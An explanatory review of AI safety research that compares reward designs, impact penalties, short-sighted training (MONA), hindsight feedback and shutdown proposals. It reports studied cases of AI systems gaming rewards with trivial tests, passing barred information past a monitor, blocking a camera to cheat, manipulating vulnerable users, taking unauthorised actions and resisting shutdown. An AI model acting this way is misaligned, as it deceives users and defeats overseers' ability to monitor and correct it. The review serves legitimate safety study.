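| Test | Specified reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Shah and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare a vase on the shortest path | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Spare a moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Pick apples, with no specified task | no | no | no | yes |
| Replace a train's battery, without being told to | no | no | no | yes |
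| Spare a vase that Alice never went near | no | yes | yes | no |

A robot penalized for any change broke the train to stop it from moving. In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted more. A robot can't learn this from an impact penalty, but Shah and colleagues aren't sure that people would want a robot to take on tasks nobody gave it.

The last test failed because Alice's route never gave her a chance to break the vase, so the robot couldn't infer from the intact vase that she wanted it unbroken. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it considered routes that passed the vase, and it then avoided breaking the vase. A similar failure could matter more for powerful systems. For example, people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the method wouldn't infer that they want it.

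The experiments gave the robot a full model of the world and a hand-picked list of relevant features. The learned reward also depends only on the state of the world, so it penalizes broken vases no matter who breaks them. Even a robot that inferred Alice's concern perfectly would still have a reason to shut the cat in the cupboard to stop it from breaking a vase.

### What an overseer can veto

Approval works much better in the cat example. The overseer scores "go round the hall" before anything breaks, so the robot doesn't lose points for what the cat does next. The robot gains nothing by restraining the cat unless the overseer thinks that's a good idea. The overseer can also approve of breaking eggs and object to breaking vases without anyone defining a baseline.

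All this depends on the overseer knowing about the vase. An overseer who thinks the hall is empty will approve the short route because it's quicker. Short-sighted training, as in *MONA*, targets multi-step tricks, so it doesn't help when the agent breaks the vase just by following an approved route. Hindsight feedback would reveal the broken vase, but it would also mean rewarding the agent for results again.

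An impact penalty can keep an agent from breaking a vase even if the overseer never thought of the vase. Krakovna and colleagues doubt that an agent can learn a general habit of avoiding side effects from human feedback alone, because that depends on the variety of situations in which it gets feedback. They suggest using human feedback and an impact penalty together.

*SEAM* (2026) provides some evidence of how much depends on noticing a hazard. It tested AI agents that operate a computer on tasks where the danger was visible only on the screen. Open-weight and flagship models carried out the harmful action in 71–92% of cases without written reasoning and 18–52% with it. When the user's instruction included one sentence describing the hazard, the rate for general-purpose models fell to 1–22%. The models could evidently recognize the action as harmful, but often didn't make the connection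 until the hazard was described. An AI overseer that reads the same screens could easily miss the same hazards.

### Language models that finish the job and do harm

*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses the term *harmful success* for cases where a coding agent completes a harmless task but also causes harm, such as deleting unrelated files or weakening access controls. Users may be less likely to notice the damage because the task went well.

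*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a similar problem on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Eleven leading models took an unauthorised action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of runs. Among the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included such an action, and a reward that checked only the goal would give those runs full marks.

The benchmark itself applies fixed rules to the record of the agent's actions to check whether the agent reached the goal and had permission for each change. If used in training, this check would be a trajectory reward. It avoids the problem of the cat because it depends only on what the agent did, but somebody has to write down the permissions for every task.

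*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that most of this work tests finished models rather than training new ones. Other methods restrict agents while they work. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to do this. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and compares each proposed action with a cautious default.

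An impact penalty is unlikely to solve the most common problem in *Task Success Is Not Enough*. Models broke the rules in 38.8% of the tasks with ambiguous instructions, compared with an average of 8.4% in the others. If a user asks an agent to email Sam and there are two Sams in the address book, emailing the wrong one changes the world about as much as emailing the right one. The agent needs to ask which Sam the user means. When *Small agents should know what their tools do* tested its trained models on tasks with ambiguous contacts, none of them had learned to ask.

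## Does the choice create a motive to manipulate the judge?

A user who asks an agent to email Sam will probably rate it highly if it reports that it sent the message, even if the message went to the wrong Sam. If training rewards high ratings, the agent can gain by making the user believe it did the task, as well as by doing it. It can also gain by influencing anything else used to score its actions, such as a sensor or a set of tests.

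### Drawing what an agent gains by controlling

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) studies such gains with *causal influence diagrams*. A diagram has one node for the agent's decision, one for each quantity the agent tries to maximise, and others for everything else that matters. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second.

The main example is a program that recommends posts and gets a reward for clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on things that interest them, and also by changing the user's opinions, which in turn affect what the user clicks on. The designers are happy with the direct route, but they don't want the program to show polarising posts that make the user click more predictably.

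An agent has a *control incentive* over a variable if its decision can affect the variable and it could score higher by setting the variable directly. To check for one, we keep the agent's best decision but give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision. Suppose angry users click on 50% of posts and calm users on 30%, and the program's best policy makes users angry. If we keep the posts but give the user the opinions that neutral posts would have left, the click rate falls from 50% to 30%. The score has changed, so the program has a control incentive over the user's opinions.

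Everitt and colleagues prove that the diagram alone shows where such incentives are possible. A control incentive over a variable can exist if and only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but no arrow leads from the decision to them, so the program has no control incentive over them. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), the same test applies to intention, since an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome helps it achieve its goal.

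The test also points to a remedy, which is to reward the program for predicted clicks instead of actual ones. A separate model predicts how many clicks each post would get from the user as they were at the start, so the program gains nothing by changing the user's opinions. But the predictions must not include the effect of earlier posts, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict clicks on each post when it appears by itself.

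A chain of arrows doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and somebody has to know which arrows to draw. Even if no chain passes through a variable, the agent may still change it as a side effect.

### What each kind of training makes worth controlling

*MONA* uses these diagrams to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with its own method. In the diagram for ordinary training, the current action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on until the task ends. Each state has an arrow to a reward, and all the rewards count.

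In MONA's diagram, the action affects the future just as much, but only the immediate reward and the overseer's approval count towards the choice of that action. No arrow leads from the later states to either of them. The theorem in the paper follows directly from the test for chains:

| Could the agent gain by controlling this? | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| The state that the current action produces | yes | yes |
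| The immediate reward | yes | yes |
| The overseer's approval of the current action | not used | yes |
| All later states | yes | no |
| All later rewards | yes | no |

A MONA agent therefore has no training incentive to disable a camera today so that it can cheat tomorrow. It does have an incentive to make the current action look good, for example by convincing the overseer that a useless step will help. If this permanently changes the overseer's judgment, the agent may get approval more easily later, but training doesn't credit the current action for that.

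The theorem assumes the diagram is correct. If the overseer looks at later events before giving approval, the diagram needs more arrows and the table no longer applies.

### Tests, loans and a camera

*MONA* reports experiments on three small tasks. In each task, both kinds of training used the same supervision and differed only in whether credit for later rewards passed back to earlier steps.

In the first task, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was mainly the share of Gemini's tests that it passed.

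The researchers trained ten copies of the model with each method. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. It scored high in training but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the training score was lower but the programs were much better.

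The demonstration is neat, but its starting point was artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act like a bad programmer to give it room to improve.

In the second task, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The model was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. But the researchers built the data so that nationality matched the "correct" decision every time, while the applicant's finances matched it only 70% of the time. A right decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

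All five copies with ordinary training learned to score higher than is possible without nationality, and they rarely set off the monitor. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary model's score fell sharply, so its summaries must have been passing on the barred information without stating it. The five MONA copies scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing it did not affect their scores.

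The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still passed on the information without mentioning nationality. They think Gemini already tended not to mention it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to get information past a monitor, but it doesn't show that the penalty caused this.

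The third task takes place on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want it to push in one box, and the task ends when the camera sees a box go in. But if the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both and score almost twice as much.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) took the final rates for the first two rows of this table from data the MONA team had released. The last row comes from Heath's own experiment.

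| Training | Blocks the camera and cheats | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

The ideal approval came from the value function of an agent that already behaved as intended, so the overseer in effect knew the right answer. In Heath's version, one small model estimated the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and another estimated the chance that it would lead to cheating. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

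The last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and 88% of the time it neither cheated nor did the task. An agent that can barely push a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, as Heath also points out. Heath adds that most of the settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might learn to do the task or to cheat.

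The original experiments provide better evidence that the incentive is what matters. An agent trained with MONA might avoid cheating only because it never discovers how. To test this, the researchers started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, and MONA training removed that behaviour. When they let agents optimise further ahead, cheating became more common. When blocking the camera took more boxes, cheating appeared only once the agents optimised even further ahead.

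The researchers also tried a series of auctions in which two bidding agents could have colluded to keep prices low. The result was inconclusive because the agents ended up bidding competitively under both kinds of training.

### Approval that depends on results

The most informative experiment changed only the source of the approval. In the loan task, the researchers had a *frozen* model, one that was no longer learning, make the decision based on the first model's summary. They used the score for that decision as the approval for the summary. Training was still short-sighted because the model that wrote the summary got no credit for its own later decision.

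The model learned to cheat again by writing summaries that steered the frozen model, and changing an applicant's nationality once more changed the decision. In the diagram, a chain now runs from the summary through the frozen model's decision to the approval, so the model can gain by controlling that decision.

This variant also raises a doubt about the earlier loan result. If summaries can steer a model that never learned to cooperate, the ordinary model's cheating may not have needed two coordinated steps. To check, the researchers gave the ordinary model's summaries to a frozen model at different points in training. Early on, the frozen model scored nearly as well as the ordinary model, so the cheating needed little coordination. Later the ordinary model did much better, which suggests that it had learned to read its own summaries.

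### Users who reward being misled

MONA leaves the agent with an incentive to make its current action look good, which can do a lot of damage when the judge is an ordinary user. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resemble everyday use, and the models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception.

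Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of finding none with a vulnerable user (0.98⁵⁰). Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the problem, because manipulated users give good ratings.

Williams and Carroll discuss two possible remedies, further safety training and AI judges that filter out bad answers during training. Neither changes what the users' ratings reward. An AI judge also has to recognise manipulation in a conversation that the user was happy with.

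### The case for showing judges the consequences

Two months later, *RLHS* proposed changing the ratings themselves, by letting judges see what happens next before they rate an answer.

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A suitable television would be worth 1 to the customer and an unsuitable one −1. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that one of the televisions is 8K, and the customer is 90% sure the claim is true, the customer expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the assistant tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, which is worth 0. The lie therefore gets a higher rating than the truth if the customer rates the assistant immediately, but a lower one if the customer waits until the television arrives and turns out to be worth −1.

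*RLHS* uses a language model to simulate the purchase and its result, because waiting for real deliveries would be slow and letting customers make bad purchases for training would be hard to justify. The simulation can predict how good the product is without using the conversation, so that nothing the assistant says can make the prediction more optimistic. The judge sees the simulated result before rating the service.

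In the main experiments, a separate language model played both the customer and the judge. When small assistants trained on immediate ratings, their ratings rose but the customer's real benefit fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings raised both.

The researchers then tested two finished assistants on 200 people, half using each. Participants had to find a product that met a given requirement. They rated the assistant before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return the product.

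| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before seeing the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying, because people could hardly tell the two assistants apart until they saw the results. Training on hindsight also seems to have made the model more truthful in general. Its average score on a test of false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50, even though it had trained only on shopping. Training on immediate ratings lowered the score to 0.43.

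These results seem to contradict the loan experiment, where letting the approval depend on a result brought the cheating back, but the two experiments differed in how well they measured results. The shop's measure was accurate by design, because the television either met the requirement or didn't, while the loan task's "correct" decisions were designed to favour one nationality. Hindsight corrects a judge's false expectations, but it also rewards an agent for exploiting any fault in how the result is measured.

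The two proposals also target different failures. An assistant can make a false claim about a television in a single answer. MONA can't prevent this if the overseer believes the claim, whereas hindsight exposes it. The assistant could also spend several messages persuading the customer that resolution hardly matters, then sell them an ordinary television. The customer would be pleased when it arrived, so a hindsight rating would reward the persuasion. Under MONA, the earlier messages would earn approval only if the overseer thought they helped the customer.

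This couldn't happen in the *RLHS* experiments, which fixed the customers' requirements in advance. Hindsight therefore looks better for short exchanges whose results somebody can check against facts, such as whether a product has a certain feature. The loan experiment is a good reason to prefer foresight for an agent that works over many steps and can affect how people measure its results.

### Rewarding some routes and not others

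MONA removes the agent's incentive to control anything in the future, including things the designer wants it to control. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the incentive only along selected causal paths. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to harm it by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs are an example.

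The agent's score for an action a is then

score(a) = expected return if the agent does a, but the delicate part develops as it would under a default action

The agent still gets credit for everything its action achieves by other routes. A simple example is rewarding the agent for the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions, because the prediction ignores any later change in those opinions.

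In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific objective scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way, even without a separate penalty for pushing people.

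An impact penalty would also discourage the push, but it would do so by penalising the change itself, while a path-specific objective only stops the agent from gaining by it. If the person falls into the river by accident, an agent with a path-specific objective takes the short way, which is sensible if the person has only moved out of the way but callous if they are drowning.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the idea on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it, and had little effect on the accuracy of the recommendations. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning it is unlikely to be harmed when nobody is trying to change it.

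The designer needs to know a lot to use this method:

- which variables affect which, so that the diagram is right
- which parts of the world are delicate, which is partly a moral choice
- how to observe the delicate parts, although beliefs are hard to measure
- how those parts would have developed under the default action.

The last item is especially hard. Farquhar and colleagues explain that when effects extend over more than one step, experiments alone generally can't separate the permitted routes from the forbidden ones, so the designer needs a simulator or further assumptions. No one can realistically expect to draw a perfect diagram of a user's mind, but the method may be practical for simpler things, such as the part of a computer that calculates the reward.

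### When the agent can change what people want

Holding a user's opinions at their starting value assumes that those are the right ones to serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* what an AI system should maximise if people's preferences change and the system can influence them.

In their example, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates this at first, so the first exposure scores −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later exposure scores 100. The total is 0 over two steps and 100 over three. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will therefore convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead.

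A shorter horizon removes this incentive but can create others. A system that looks only one step ahead will show clickbait because it gets a click now, even if it loses the user's trust later. A system that looks further ahead can learn not to show it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people. This is consistent with MONA's theorem, under which the agent can still gain by controlling the state that its current action produces, and that state can include the user's current mood.

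Using only Bob's original preferences has problems too. If he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will try to keep him one, even if he starts to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose judgement counts and find a fault in each.

| What the system maximises | Main fault |
|---|---|
| The person's satisfaction at each moment | It pays to make the person easier to satisfy |
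| The person's final judgement of everything | It pays to win the person over by any means |
| Satisfaction by the person's original preferences | Those preferences may become locked in |
| Satisfaction by the preferences they would have had without the system | The system can't help them to develop better ones |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no influence on preferences allowed | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
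| Satisfaction at the current moment only | Clickbait pays |
| Satisfaction by one chosen set of preferences | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Only changes that every version of the person prefers to inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

Ordinary RLHF resembles the second row in one respect, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

If the description of the world included the person's state of mind, a reward could depend on whether Bob believes in conspiracies. Somebody would still have to decide whether to please Bob as he was before his beliefs changed or as he is afterwards. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change that most people would welcome, such as when a student hates the first month of piano lessons and is later glad to have had them. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics which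 influence is legitimate.

A ban on all influence would rule out tutors and therapy chatbots, whose purpose is to change people. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people usually help each other in acceptable ways without agreeing on a theory of whose preferences count.

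## Does the choice decide whether an agent seeks power?

An agent that can change what people want already has some power over them. Many researchers expect capable AI agents to seek power more generally, by gathering resources and resisting attempts to switch them off. They argue that resources and survival help with almost any goal, an idea they call *instrumental convergence*. For example, a robot can't deliver a box or win at chess after it has been switched off.

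Those goals all concern results. A robot whose only goal is never to turn left would still meet that goal if it were switched off. So the argument depends on what goals are about, and perhaps on what a learned reward scores.

### A lamp and an off switch

Alexander Turner, who also helped develop attainable utility preservation, turned the argument into a counting problem. In a small example, an agent controls a lamp. On its first move, the agent either switches itself off or stays on. If it switches itself off, the lamp stays dark for the next three steps. If it stays on, it makes the lamp red or blue at each of those steps, so it can produce 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of colours.

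That makes nine possible histories. Suppose we assign nine different values to them at random, and the agent's goal is to reach the history with the highest value. The dark history has the highest value in only 1/9 of the possible assignments, so 8/9 of these goals favour staying on, although survival is not part of any of them.

A state reward gives a weaker result. It assigns one value each to dark, red and blue, and the agent adds up the values over the three steps. The agent does best by keeping the lamp in the most valuable state throughout, so switching off is best in 1 of 3 deals.

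Suppose the goal also depends on which buttons the agent presses. In Turner's model, an agent that is off still chooses an action at every step, but its actions have no effect. There are then eight ways to press the buttons while off and eight while on, so the highest-valued way is equally likely to be in either group.

| What the goal depends on | Options if off, 3 steps | Options if on, 3 steps | Share favouring staying on, 3 steps | Share, 10 steps |
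|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour at each step, added up | 1 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| The whole sequence of colours | 1 | 8 | 89% | 99.9% |
| The whole sequence of colours and buttons | 8 | 8 | 50% | 50% |

A goal about whole histories strengthens the tendency to seek power, because each extra step doubles the number of coloured sequences while there is still only one dark one. In Turner's example, where an agent flips pixels in an image for 50 steps, a random goal is about 10¹¹⁷ times less likely to favour death than two random picks from all the atoms in the universe are to land on the same atom. Including the agent's actions in the history removes the tendency, because the sequences of presses on buttons that no longer work multiply just as fast.

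The first row is a state reward, and the other two are trajectory rewards. An action reward that the agent sums over a long life falls between 50% and 67%. An agent that trains only on its next score compares one score for switching off with one for staying on, so random scores favour neither. The result therefore depends on both the reward domain and how far ahead the agent looks.

A commenter on Turner's argument described a similar effect in chess programs. When a program scored positions at random, searching more moves ahead still made it play better. It tended to choose moves that left it more legal moves later, which is useful in chess.

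The 50% in the last row is less reassuring than it looks. A robot that is really off presses no buttons, and if its history ended at shutdown, the count would be eight to one again. Most random goals about colours and buttons are also useless, since an agent pursuing one would appear to twitch at random.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) changes the count in the opposite direction by adding options to the off side. Suppose a switched-off agent enters "Dreamland", where it moves freely between 100 harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. With a state reward, the highest value lands in Dreamland in 100 of 102 deals, so 98% of goals favour switching off. If a capable agent would value all the dreams alike, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. Otherwise, designers have an easy way to make agents switch themselves off.

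### From random goals to trained ones

People don't choose rewards at random. In 2023 Turner added a warning that the counting argument, though mathematically correct, was practically irrelevant to alignment. A reward changes a network during training but doesn't necessarily become the network's goal, and real agents don't follow optimal policies. Turner's later work on power-seeking dropped the assumption that they do.

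Krakovna and Kramár tried to make the count better reflect training in 2023. They assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward that leads to the best behaviour in the states the agent has visited. The training data therefore doesn't constrain rewards in other states. Suppose the agent reaches a new place where it can shut down or enter any of nine unfamiliar rooms, each of which it can keep returning to. If a reward makes shutting down best, swapping the value of being shut down with the value of one of the rooms gives a new reward that makes shutting down a mistake, provided the agent discounts the future only slightly. There are nine such swaps, so at most about one reward in ten favours shutting down.

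In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an albino snake just because they have never seen one. Trained networks also apply what they have learned to new cases. This objection seems right, so "one in ten" is not a forecast. But it doesn't show which lesson an agent will apply. An agent that has earned rewards for finishing thousands of tasks may have learned that stopping early is bad.

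The experiments so far don't settle this. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88–95% of runs. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then removed the resistance completely in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance therefore looks like the result of conflicting instructions. Schlatter's study didn't compare reward domains, so it can't show whether a different reward would have helped.

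An agent that prefers to stay switched on may still be far from wanting to take over the world. Thorstad points out that money helps with most goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But its answer is weak evidence of how an agent will act, because in the *SEAM* tests models often carried out actions that they could recognise as harmful once someone described the hazard.

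*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) studies agents with any utility function over final outcomes. In many situations, none of the options clearly gives the agent more power than the others, so the theory predicts nothing. The paper argues that the theory predicts more when an agent has a chance of absolute or near-absolute power, which would make it most useful in the most dangerous situations.

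### What counts as an outcome

Another argument for goal-directed AI starts from rationality. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose choices between gambles meet four conditions acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. Someone who breaks these conditions can lose money for nothing, for example by paying a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another to swap that for a mushroom one, and a third to get the onion pizza back.

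Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that the theorem doesn't specify what an outcome is. If the customer enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, paying for it isn't a mistake. Any behaviour maximises some utility function over histories that include actions. For example, the function can give 1 to histories in which the agent always does what it was going to do anyway, and 0 to all others. So being coherent in this sense doesn't imply that an agent will seek power.

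Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that training usually grades later results, so an agent that keeps spending resources only to end up where it started will get poor grades. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, arguing that coherence still pushes agents towards having goals.

Yudkowsky's reply adds a premise about training, which makes the choice of reward relevant. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* similarly argues that future superintelligence (ASI) would be ruthless by default, because reinforcement learning and planning algorithms look for actions that maximise an objective by any available means. That is a serious concern if the objective is a distant result. But an agent can search just as hard for the action that its overseer will approve of most. It then has a control incentive over the approval, but not necessarily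 over everything that happens afterwards.

### Staying in control and ending up in control

Byrnes argues that an agent will resist correction if it cares only about the state of the world long after it acts. Suppose an agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in 2050. Letting people switch it off would probably mean fewer paperclips. We could add the goal that people are in control in 2050, but the agent could still seize control now and hand it back in 2049. People want to *remain* in control, and the state of the world in 2050 doesn't show whether they did.

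Byrnes sketched an agent that scores each plan in two ways, by how many paperclips it will produce and by how well it fits the idea "the humans will remain in control". The agent would reject a plan to delete the second score, because that plan fits the idea badly. Byrnes left open how an agent could learn the idea reliably, and what it would do in strange situations where the idea breaks down. One commenter expected the agent to find plans that fool whatever part of it recognises human control.

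Other commenters questioned the distinction itself:

- Earlier proposals for agents that accept correction already used rewards or utilities over histories. Byrnes accepted this.
- States contain records. If a logbook lists everything that happens, a preference about its contents in 2050 is also a preference about the years before. Byrnes replied that an agent would forge a logbook if it could, and that a logbook nobody can forge amounts to a preference about histories.
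- Histories are consequences too. Byrnes had contrasted preferences over future states with "preferences over trajectories", but Turner's count finds more power-seeking for histories of observations than for states.

Because of the confusion, Byrnes replaced the term "preferences over trajectories" with "other kinds of preferences", meaning any that aren't only about the future state of the world. One example is a rule against turning left now. The change seems right, because the lamp example shows that a preference over trajectories can produce either the strongest tendency to seek power or none.

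A ranking of histories also handles conditional requests poorly, such as the request that the agent switch off if people press the button. Suppose the agent ranks "nobody presses it" first, "someone presses it and the agent switches off" second, and "someone presses it and the agent stays on" last. The agent will switch off when someone presses the button, but it has an incentive to keep people from pressing it. If we reverse the first two, it has an incentive to get someone to press it. Only an exact tie between those two removes both incentives.

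### Comparing only lives of the same length

A small change is enough to break a tie between two options. If an agent is indifferent between a short life and a long one, adding a single paperclip to the long life makes it prefer that one.

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved that, under some standard conditions, an agent that expects to do better with its shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the consequences of what it does to the button. Thorstad objects that an agent that respects people's wishes would also care whether it had disobeyed them. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. Thornley answers that it would be hard to train a reliable aversion to tampering with the button.

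*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) therefore proposes a backup that could work even if the agent has bad goals. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The agent ranks many pairs of lives that end after the same number of steps, but has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it chooses between those at random and keeps doing so even if one of them improves. Similarly, someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but still prefer mint with the chips to mint without.

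An agent in the real world rarely chooses how long it will live, but its actions change how likely it is to live longer. In Thornley's example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow a shutdown or give up a paperclip to resist it.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a short life | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of a long life | 10% | 90% |
| Paperclips in a short life | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips in a long life | 3 | 2 |
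| Average paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because resisting yields more paperclips on average. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Allowing the shutdown yields one more paperclip whether the life is short or long, so the agent allows it.

The proof needs further conditions. One is that the agent won't give up anything it values to shift the odds between options when it has no preference between them. Another is that resisting shutdown always makes the agent lose something it values. More precisely, some way of allowing shutdown must be at least as good for the agent as resisting, for every length of life, and better for some lengths. Thornley argues that this is almost always true, because resisting uses up time and energy.

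Thornley also discusses cases where the condition fails. The agent might build its factory on top of the only off button because the site is convenient. More than one off switch would help. In a harder case, the agent treats surviving after it resists as evidence of its own power, so it expects 10 paperclips in that long life instead of 2. Resisting is then worse in a short life but better in a long one, and the proof no longer applies. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly any resistance would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist only enough to raise its chance of a long life from 10% to 10.01%.

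The agent can still invest. Suppose it can earn a user $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later. A stronger version of the rule adds up the results across the possible lengths of life and ignores how likely each length is. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

This proposal needs a wide reward domain. A state reward won't work, because the agent can collect more of it by running longer. A trajectory reward can account for length, but it gives every trajectory a number, so any two can be compared. Thornley's training method therefore uses a reward that depends on several episodes. The reward is lower when the agent keeps choosing the same length, and because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, its best strategy is to choose at random.

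Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward in gridworlds, and that their agents scored close to the maximum both for choosing lengths evenly and for collecting coins within each length. But Thorstad objects that running for longer is often worthwhile. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect 100. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while one that chooses lengths evenly presses it half the time and averages 50.5 coins. Thornley's rule also implies that a robot won't accept even a small loss for a repair whose only benefit is to keep it running longer. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how likely ordinary training is to produce agents that resist shutdown.

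### Testing what learned rewards pass on

Researchers could measure this without assuming that all rewards are equally likely. They would collect one set of human judgements about ordinary tasks without an off switch, then learn hundreds of state, action and trajectory rewards from it, varying the random starting point each time. They would then add an off switch to a new environment and check whether the best policy for each learned reward avoids the switch. This would show how often learned rewards favour survival, a frequency that Krakovna and Kramár had to assume.

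The researchers would also have to train agents on these rewards, because an agent may not adopt the incentives of its reward. They should vary how far ahead the agents optimise separately from the reward domain. Otherwise, they might attribute an effect of short-sighted training to action rewards. They could also train another group of agents on judgements that include a few shutdown requests. If those agents accept shutdown in new situations regardless of the reward domain, better data would be an easier remedy than either a narrower domain or Thornley's method.
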